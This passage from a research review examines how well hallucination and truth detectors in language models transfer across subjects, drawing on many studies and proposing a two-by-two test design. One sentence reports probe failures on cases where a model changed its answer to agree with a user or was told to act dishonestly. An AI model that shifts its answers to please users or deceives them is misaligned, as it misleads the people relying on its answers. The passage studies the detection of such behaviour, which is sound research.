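QAOD is the researchers' own method. It takes the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and at the end of the answer, h_A, and removes the part of h_A that points in the same direction as h_Q:

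v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q ÷ ‖h_Q‖²) × h_Q

If h_Q were (2, 0) and h_A were (3, 1), removing the part of h_A that lies along h_Q would leave v as (0, 1). In the two models Yao and colleagues examined, the removed part shifted most between general and biomedical questions, and v shifted least. A probe using only v, trained without any BioASQ examples, came within about 0.02 of its in-subject score.

Adding features of the question raised the score of probes trained on BioASQ by about 0.065 but lowered the score of probes trained on general questions by 0.05. Those features probably help a probe identify difficult questions of a familiar kind, which is less useful in a new subject. The study used one random seed and tested transfer to only one dataset, so the small loss for v may not hold elsewhere.

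### Probes trained on long answers

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, also did well on new material. The probes score every token (a word or piece of a word), and each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token. The training data combined long factual answers with short answers to TriviaQA questions. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The "adapted" probe was trained together with small additions to the model's own layers.

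| Test set | Used in training? | Simple probe | Adapted probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | Yes | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Yes | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.810 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | No | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.604 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | No | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

Both probes scored as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, though medicine was not entirely new to them because their training prompts included topics such as viral DNA replication. MATH is a harder test of transfer because it has no names or dates to flag, and the probes had to judge whole solutions. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did slightly better on MATH than the simple probe (0.852 against 0.845) without any training. No probes were trained on HealthBench or MATH, so the size of any transfer loss there is unknown.

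They did make the full comparison for answer length, using Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on short ones. On LongFact, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones, regardless of the number of training examples. A probe trained on short trivia answers could therefore do badly on long legal answers because of their length rather than their subject.

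The choice of training data also mattered in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), which tested a detector on every pairing of six datasets. The detector often transferred relatively well when trained on CoQA, a set of conversations with follow-up questions.

### Near-chance results on new datasets

Other probes have failed almost completely on new data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth answers, using Llama 2 7B. The detectors scored 0.70 to 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD.

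The RAGTruth scores make the fall look larger than it is, because they pool three tasks with different hallucination rates. A rule that flags every text written from business data and no others scored 0.712. Within single tasks, the best simple probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69, so its score had less room to fall.

Results for ReDeEP allow a fairer comparison. This detector weighs how much a model draws on the supplied document against how much it draws on memory, using settings that researchers tune on labeled data. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, it scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using the settings tuned on Dolly lowered its score by only 0.03.

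Some of the near-chance scores may come from a misplaced cutoff. In six of nine pairings of training and test task, one detector flagged every answer and had an AUROC of exactly 0.5000. That would happen if the researchers computed AUROC from the detector's yes-or-no verdicts instead of its underlying scores, which might still have ranked the answers usefully. SAPLMA's results don't show this pattern, but it still scored only 0.552 on SQuAD.

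### Hallucination neurons in six subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer across more subjects. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the size of its output weights, and trained classifiers that select a small set of neurons to predict wrong answers. They tested every classifier on all six subjects. The table gives AUROC averaged over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The last two columns come from the published results for each pair of subjects.

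| Test subject | Trained on the same subject | Average of the five other training subjects | Best other training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.536 | 0.601 (moral) |
| Moral judgment | 0.846 | 0.574 | 0.634 (general) |
| Finance | 0.811 | 0.568 | 0.618 (moral) |
| Science | 0.802 | 0.590 | 0.698 (law) |
| Law | 0.796 | 0.597 | 0.722 (science) |
| Code | 0.585 | 0.515 | 0.530 (moral) |

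In five of the six subjects, a classifier that looked nearly useless did well after training on that subject. The exception was code, where training on code raised the score by only 0.07, so most of the shortfall there must have another cause.

The second column is also hard to explain by verifiability. Moral judgments have one of the highest scores, though people often disagree about them. Code has the lowest, though experts can test whether a program has a security flaw. (A "hallucination" in this study is any answer that differs from the benchmark's answer key, so even the moral questions had definite labels.)

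Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the classifiers don't transfer. They selected each classifier's neurons from hundreds of thousands using at most 1,000 questions, which means many different sets could have worked about equally well. When they retrained a classifier on the same subject with a new random seed, the two sets of neurons had an average overlap of only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

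Each subject is represented by a single dataset, and the datasets differ in format. The researchers suggest that detectors transfer between law and science because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple choice, which could also explain the transfer.

Format might explain why some classifiers did much worse than chance. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions with Nemotron 4B. The researchers interpret this as neurons that signal errors in one subject and correct answers in the other. But the score could also be this low if the model's errors were mostly wrong "yes" answers on code and mostly wrong "no" answers on moral questions, because a classifier that had only learned to recognize "yes" would then rank the moral answers backwards. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

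### Predicting errors from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will answer correctly. They took the model's hidden state at the end of each question and measured its position along the line from the average for wrongly answered questions to the average for correctly answered ones. They computed this line from TriviaQA and tested it on other questions.

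The table averages their results over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The accuracy columns use a fixed cutoff chosen on the training data and appear to weight right and wrong answers equally, so 0.50 is chance.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Accuracy, trained on TriviaQA | Accuracy, trained on the test subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
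| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked answers to the city questions well, but its cutoff did not transfer. For Ministral 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.840 and an accuracy of 0.500 on these questions, so nearly all the scores must have fallen on one side of the cutoff.

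On GSM8K the ranking itself was poor. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.66, so the hidden states contained some information about which problems the model would get wrong. With Llama 3.3 70B, reading layer 32 instead of layer 76 raised the TriviaQA probe's AUROC from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K and from 0.835 to 0.979 on simple arithmetic. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the better layer separately for each test set.

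Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on a text embedding of each question, which contains nothing about the model's internal state. On TriviaQA, the classifier averaged 0.81 and the probe 0.78, but on the city questions the classifier scored 0.68 and the probe 0.84. The probe must therefore have learned more than the wording of difficult trivia questions. But because the probe has no access to the model's answer, it can only estimate how likely the model is to get a question wrong.

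### When typical scores differ between subjects

If a detector's typical scores differ between subjects, pooling the subjects can hide its accuracy. Suppose correct answers score 10 in mathematics and 20 in history, and wrong answers score 11 and 21. The detector separates correct from wrong answers perfectly within each subject, but a combined ranking rates correct history answers as more suspicious than wrong mathematics answers.

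In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) found this problem in detectors that measure the geometry of hidden states without training a probe. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect answers to multiplication problems, questions about the years of historical events, and questions about how often a word appears in a list. The "hidden score" measures how widely the hidden states spread, and the "attention score" measures how much each token attends to itself.

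| Measure, for the largest errors | Mathematics | History | Counting | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Each of these AUROCs comes from the layer that gave the highest one. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and the best was 30 or 31 for mathematics but usually between 14 and 16 for history and counting. A detector that uses only a layer suited to mathematics could therefore make history look harder than it is.

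To put the subjects on a common scale, Yeats and colleagues changed each numerical answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 and recomputed the score for each altered version:

normalized score = (original score − average of altered versions) ÷ standard deviation of altered versions

On the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's combined AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89.

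Removing the differences between subjects can't account for all of that gain. Before normalization, the hidden score averaged only 0.68 on these errors across the three subjects taken separately. The altered versions also show whether the original answer stands out from similar numbers. If the original answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of the altered versions is the correct answer. The method suits questions with numerical answers, but it is less clear how to alter a legal argument or a medical explanation.

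### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training within a subject can improve a detector without teaching it to recognize errors in general. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict how likely they were to correctly answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They tested the models on whole topics kept out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on those topics was 0.73.

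The researchers then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or just consistency. Accuracy here is the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log(M)

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when the model always picks the same option. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

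On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It often predicted success on questions that it consistently got wrong. On held-out arithmetic, which closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when tested on science and medicine. Across all the datasets, the predictions followed consistency more closely as the test questions became less similar to the training questions. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how often they were right on familiar kinds of question, but could use consistency on any kind of question.

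Predictions that track how consistent a model's answers are miss confident errors, just as consistency-based detectors do. A model trained this way on trivia might flag a point of maritime law on which it is uncertain, but if it has learned a false rule and repeats it every time, it will probably predict that its answer is correct. Training on examples from maritime law could help, but part of the improvement would come from the model learning which topics it tends to get wrong.

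The medical result also shows that "the same subject" can be too loose a description of the training data. The models were trained on tens of thousands of medical questions, yet they still followed consistency on medical topics missing from their training, such as ophthalmology. The study covers only multiple-choice questions that models answered without reasoning first, so results could differ for free-form answers.

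### Whether one truth direction serves all subjects

If models represented truth the same way in every subject, a single well-trained probe could work on all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for such a representation in Llama 2 7B. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate there and 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where chance was 50%. When they trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, accuracy on the same eight datasets rose to about 70%, although none of the test tasks appeared in training. Using more varied training data helped much more than using more examples, and ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

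Some of the loss remained after the broader training. When Liu and colleagues added examples from the test datasets themselves, a logistic regression probe's accuracy rose from 69% to 79%. The average gain was about 4 percentage points on question answering and 21 on summaries. Some of the gain on summaries may come from writing style, because the researchers had GPT models write wrong answers for many of the datasets.

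Two subjects may share a truth signal even if a probe trained on one fails on the other. Suppose a model's hidden states contain a general truth signal and a clearer one that works only for history. A probe trained on history will rely mostly on the clearer signal and fail on chemistry, while a probe trained on both subjects will rely more on the general one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and type-specific truth signals in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one type of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the others. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or had been told to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so the narrower probes had missed a shared direction.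 After the researchers removed the shared directions from the hidden states, new probes could still detect truth within the type they were trained on but did little better than chance on the others.

Whether a detector works on a new subject may depend less on the subject than on how the model has to work out whether a claim is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes between layers 4 and 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared only in the middle layers.

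Truth became readable much later in the model for arithmetic than for simple facts. It also became readable late for statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Those statements use the same kind of geographical knowledge as the statement about Paris and are almost as easy to check, but the model has to count as well as recall facts.

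## How to tell a limit of the detector from a limit of the subject

When detectors do badly on a subject, people often conclude that the subject is to blame. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Detectors score low on claims in subject X.
2. Claims in subject X are hard to check.
3. Therefore, the difficulty of checking claims is what limits detection in subject X.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false.

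### What each step needs

The first premise needs a fair comparison. Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of one detector on one benchmark, so a low score alone doesn't establish anything about the subject. Cherif, for example, treats the very different base rates of the three domains as a central reason their scores differed.

The second premise needs a stated checker, body of evidence and budget, and it has to be about the claims in the test, not the reputation of their field. Automatically sorting claims by verifiability can also mislead. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) has a language model sort sentences into verifiable, ambiguous and unverifiable. Its examples of unverifiable sentences include "Employees have 52 days to accept" and one about a rating of 4.0 stars from three reviews. A reader who knew which offer or business these sentences referred to could easily check both.

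A low score shows a limit of the subject only if nothing else caused it. Detectors also fail for reasons that don't depend on whether a person could look up the claim. In the maze test by Villuri and colleagues, anyone could check the claims exactly, yet the probe scored only 0.58 on long paths. Dubanowska and colleagues saw detectors fall to chance on a new dataset. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* traces missed errors to the recall process that also produces correct answers.

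Labeling also makes it hard to infer from a low score that a subject's claims can't be checked. Researchers have to decide which claims are false before they can compute a score, so somebody was able to check the claims unless the labels were guesses, in which case the guesses may explain the low score. Hard-to-check claims can still lower a score indirectly. Their labels may be wrong, the detector may lack documents that the labelers had, or the model may have learned little about the facts because little was published about them.

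A researcher can test for the other causes by changing one thing and scoring the same answers again.

| Suspected cause | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Bad labels | Have experts relabel the answers |
| Weak readout | Apply a different readout to the same hidden states |
| Information missing from the model | Have a second model read the answers |
| Training on another subject | Retrain the detector on subject X |
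| Missing documents | Give the detector the evidence that the labelers used |

If one of these changes clearly raises the score, the nature of the claims can't explain that part of the shortfall. But if none of them helps, the claims may still be checkable. The maze claims would probably have looked uncheckable by this method if the researchers had tried only probes on one small model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes the same ambiguity for a single claim: a probe score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.

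### Why uncheckable claims have no score

Nobody can directly measure a detector's accuracy on claims that can't be checked. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways to get truthful verdicts from a model without correct labels for the task. They warn that these methods are most useful where no correct labels exist, so a method could fail there without anyone noticing.

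Good results on the checkable claims don't show how well a detector does on the rest. Suppose a researcher can label 80 of 100 claims, 40 hallucinated and 40 sound, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on those. The detector ranks ten of the remaining claims as more suspicious than all the labeled ones, and the other ten as less suspicious. The 80 labels are consistent with an AUROC on all 100 claims of 0.87, if the suspicious ten are hallucinated and the other ten are sound, or of 0.51, if the reverse is true.

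Slow or expensive checking creates a milder version of the same problem. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, points out that checking a claim about a historical figure requires either an expert or a model with web search. It considers both too slow and expensive to provide feedback at the scale needed to train a model.

### Ways around the missing labels

The simplest option is to record a detector's scores today and label the claims later, once an election is over or a sealed archive opens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after a model's training to study what it doesn't know. Forecasts are an awkward test, though, because the outcome may not be settled when the model makes the claim, so even a perfect readout could find only a good guess. A sealed diary avoids this problem because its contents are already fixed. In both cases, the claims that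 eventually become checkable may differ from those that never do.

Researchers can also withhold evidence from the model. Hu and colleagues asked models questions about pairs of scientists, with and without the scientists' profiles. Given only the names, the models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and setting. With both profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. However, the profiles came from Wikipedia and were probably in the models' training data. Withholding them therefore makes claims harder to check without reproducing the case where no public evidence exists.

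In an artificial world, a program generates the facts, so every label is exact and a researcher can decide what information the model receives. But such worlds leave out the conflicting sources, vague wording and expert disagreement that make many real claims hard to check.

Expert review uses real claims, but it is slow. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, about one claim in twenty was hallucinated. At that rate, an expert would have to check about 1,000 claims to find 50 hallucinations. If each claim took six minutes, as facts did in the health study described earlier, the work would take 100 hours. Experts also can't label claims they can't check, so the hardest claims tend to drop out of the sample.

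Finally, researchers can take a dataset with good labels and deliberately make some of them wrong to measure how far a detector's score falls for a known share of errors. The results are a poor guide to the effect of real annotators' mistakes, which are not random, and the test doesn't make the claims any harder to check.

### A two-by-two test

A better test would vary verifiability and readout quality together, within one subject. Suppose a researcher asks a model about the history of a town and divides the model's claims into two groups. Evidence for the "checkable" claims is online, while evidence for the "uncheckable" ones exists only in an unpublished parish archive that the researcher has read. The researcher can therefore label both groups equally well. The groups should also match in question format, length and base rate.

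Two detectors then score every claim without using any documents. The weak one is the model's stated confidence, and the strong one is a probe trained on separate claims from both groups. The table gives invented AUROCs for three possible outcomes.

| Invented outcome | Checkable, weak readout | Checkable, strong readout | Uncheckable, weak readout | Uncheckable, strong readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
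| Only readout matters | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Only verifiability matters | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The two interact | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A study that used the strong readout on the checkable claims and the weak one on the uncheckable claims would get 0.85 and 0.62 in all three cases, so its results could not show which explanation was right. Published comparisons run this risk whenever the detector, or how well it suits the data, changes along with the subject.

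If only readout matters, a better detector would remove the whole gap. If only verifiability matters, improving the readout does nothing for either group. If the two interact, the better readout helps only with the checkable claims, and its average gain would overstate what it can do for the others. The size of the interaction is:

interaction = (strong − weak, checkable claims) − (strong − weak, uncheckable claims)

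This gives 0.23 − 0 = 0.23 in the bottom row and zero in the other two. Measuring the interaction takes a lot of data. With 250 hallucinated and 250 sound claims in each group, the margin of error is up to about ±0.08. With 50 of each, it could reach ±0.20, almost as large as the 0.23 effect.

The design has a serious confound. If nobody published the archive, the model never learned from it, so the probe's low scores on uncheckable claims could come from the model's missing information rather than from the lack of public evidence. One solution is to train a copy of the model on half of the archive. If the probe does well on the facts in that half, which outsiders still can't check, missing information was the limit.

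The "strong" readout must also be able to recover the true answer when the hidden states contain it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fails even though the true answer is still recoverable. In all its training cases, the true answer matched the answer the model was supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either one. Ordinary validation on similar cases did not expose the problem. A probe fitted on cases where the two answers differed recovered the true answer with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer, although it also used a larger training set.

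### Artificial worlds with exact answers

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built *HalluWorld*, a benchmark that defines a hallucination as any claim that is false in a fully specified world. They control that world, what the model can observe of it, and which source the model should trust when sources conflict, so they can change one factor and keep the others fixed.

The benchmark has 839 questions about grid worlds with rooms, doors, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about the contents of a computer's terminal. The table gives the share of wrong answers for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, the best model tested. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

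| What the question requires | Grid worlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes or effects | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognizing that the answer can't be known | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Combining several observations | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

A computer can check every answer about the grid worlds, yet the error rate ranges from 0.1% to 25.3%. Since the answers are all equally checkable, the difference has to come from what the model must do to answer.

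How the evidence was presented also mattered. GPT-4o-mini was wrong 18.8% of the time when it received a grid world as a list of objects and 39.5% of the time when it received a drawing in text characters. More evidence did not always help. On one set of questions about causes, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board explaining the rules and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one.

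The unanswerable questions are especially useful for the two-by-two design. The researchers know that the model's observations don't determine the answer, so they can label any definite answer as unsupported without knowing whether it is true. They can then score detectors on claims that the available evidence doesn't settle, as long as "hallucinated" means unsupported rather than false.

*HalluWorld* scores the models' answers and doesn't test detectors. A natural next step would be to run several detectors on the same answers, so that the detector varies while every claim stays checkable. The grid worlds and chess would suit this better than the terminal questions, whose labels are less certain because GPT-5.4 both wrote the questions and judged whether each had a clear answer.

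### How easily people spot false claims about images

Two studies from 2026 measured checkability by asking people to find errors. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, had a model describe photographs in detail and told it to guess when unsure, which encourages mistakes. Forty volunteers then saw each photograph with a short description that had at most one wrong word, and they had 15 seconds to look for it.

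Five people judged each item. The researchers called an error "obvious" if at least four of them found it. They called it "elusive" if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. In one example, everyone noticed that a sky described as cloudless had clouds in it, but only one person in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood. The final dataset has 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 correct descriptions. (The volunteers gave 4,470 responses, enough for five judgments on only 894 items, so they can't have rated all 1,259.)

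Pang and colleagues then asked three small models whether each description matched its image, with "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain" as the possible answers. In effect, they used the models as detectors. For each type of error, they subtracted the average hidden state for correct descriptions from the average for false ones. This gives a direction *r*, scaled to length 1, which they removed from each hidden state *x* while the model was running:

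new state = x − α × (r · x) × r

Here α sets the strength of the change. The table shows how much the probability of a wrong verdict fell, in percentage points.

| Model | Obvious errors, obvious direction | Obvious errors, elusive direction | Elusive errors, obvious direction | Elusive errors, elusive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.1 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
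| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 35.3 | 17.5 | 26.6 | 19.4 |

The researchers conclude, partly from tests at many strengths, that each direction works best on its own type of error. The table supports this only in relative terms. For two of the models, the obvious direction worked better on both types of error, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the elusive direction did. With LLaVA, the obvious direction's advantage shrank from about 18 points on obvious errors to 7 on elusive ones, which fits the conclusion. The same shift was only about 1 point with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test set had only about 88 obvious and 55 elusive errors.

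Wrong verdicts can also become less common without detection improving. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 26.3 points of the 32.1-point drop went to "Uncertain" and only 5.8 to the correct answer. Every description in these two groups is false, so a model could also improve by answering "No" more often. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing directions that had little effect on verdicts about correct descriptions.

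Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, with 65 volunteers, a 20-second limit and 2,728 items. They trained the same three models with rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones. The penalty was proportional to 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of people who had judged the item correctly, so errors that people often miss drew larger penalties. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly before and after this training.

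| Model | Obvious, before | Obvious, after | Elusive, before | Elusive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% | 77.7% | 27.9% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0% | 82.9% | 37.9% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4% | 82.0% | 32.7% | 65.1% |

Both before and after training, the models did worse on items that people found hard. But training raised accuracy on these elusive items by 26 to 32 points, at least about as much as on the obvious ones. Two of the trained models did better on elusive items than they had on obvious ones before training. Training didn't change how hard the items were for people, so most of the original shortfall came from the models.

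Training also affected how easy the remaining errors were to spot. Ten people judged 100 false statements from each version of LLaVA without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the original model's errors, 60% of those left after ordinary training that rewarded only accuracy, and 77.2% of those left after training with the extra penalties. If the drop after ordinary training holds more widely, a subject could seem to become less verifiable just because an improved model no longer made the easiest errors.

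Whether people can spot an error is only one sense of "verifiable". In both studies, the volunteers had the evidence in front of them and a few seconds to use it. Their ratings don't cover claims for which the evidence is missing or experts disagree. It may also be unclear whether some elusive errors are errors. The larger study gives the wooden boat as an example of an elusive error because its material is hard to determine from the image, which makes it hard to be sure that the claim is false.

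The kind of claim is also an unreliable guide. The larger study found a very similar mix of claim types among obvious and elusive errors, although the smaller one associates elusive errors with fine details such as materials. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), which recorded brain signals from 27 people, participants recognized 86% of errors about attributes, 89% about entities and 91% about relations. These differences were not statistically significant.

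*CLOSE* (2026) keeps the image claims the same and changes the readout. It asks LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each object in a description is in the image, then groups the objects by the probability of a "yes". Within these groups, that probability separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding hidden states raised the range to 0.65 to 0.86. The first range is low partly because grouping objects by a score removes most of the differences in that score. The improvement still shows that the hidden states contained information that was missing from the model's answer.

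### Studies that come close to crossing both factors

No paper or forum post appears to report the full two-by-two test, which would compare both readouts at both levels of verifiability within one subject. Pang, Ye and colleagues report training results with the right pattern, but they changed the model rather than the readout and measured its answers to several kinds of question.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods on 16 models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each subject included true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even though the researchers had added a way for them to abstain. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The quality of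 the readout therefore affected accuracy within a single subject, including on statements the models could not have learned about. But no real place's archive contains a true version of a statement about an invented city, so these statements can't supply the true and false claims that the "uncheckable" half of the design needs.

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions. An ideal method would give correct solutions a high truth score, wrong solutions a low one, and opinions something in between. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. One method repeatedly fed the model's own verdicts back to it as examples and ended up marking every liberal answer correct. However, the test compares two subjects, and some methods just learned to tell mathematics from politics.

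Another of their tests used factual political statements that already had labels. Most methods picked up a statement's political leaning instead of its truth, even though the prompt clearly specified truth. The low scores came from finding the wrong feature, but someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the subject matter.

Hu and colleagues tested eight detectors, counting two versions of MiniCheck separately, on the same Llama 3.1 8B answers to their scientist questions, with the same labels. The table arranges the scores in a similar grid, showing the lowest and highest AUROC with and without the scientists' profiles.

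| Evidence | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| No profiles | 0.528 (semantic entropy) | 0.657 (SAPLMA) |
| Full profiles | 0.809 (MiniCheck, "unilateral") | 0.987 (MiniCheck, "contrastive") |

Both the evidence and the method made a large difference. Even with complete profiles, the two versions of MiniCheck differed by 0.178. Hu and colleagues caution that detectors with profiles are not directly comparable to those without, because their inputs differed. The grid also can't show whether evidence and method interact, because no method appears in both rows.
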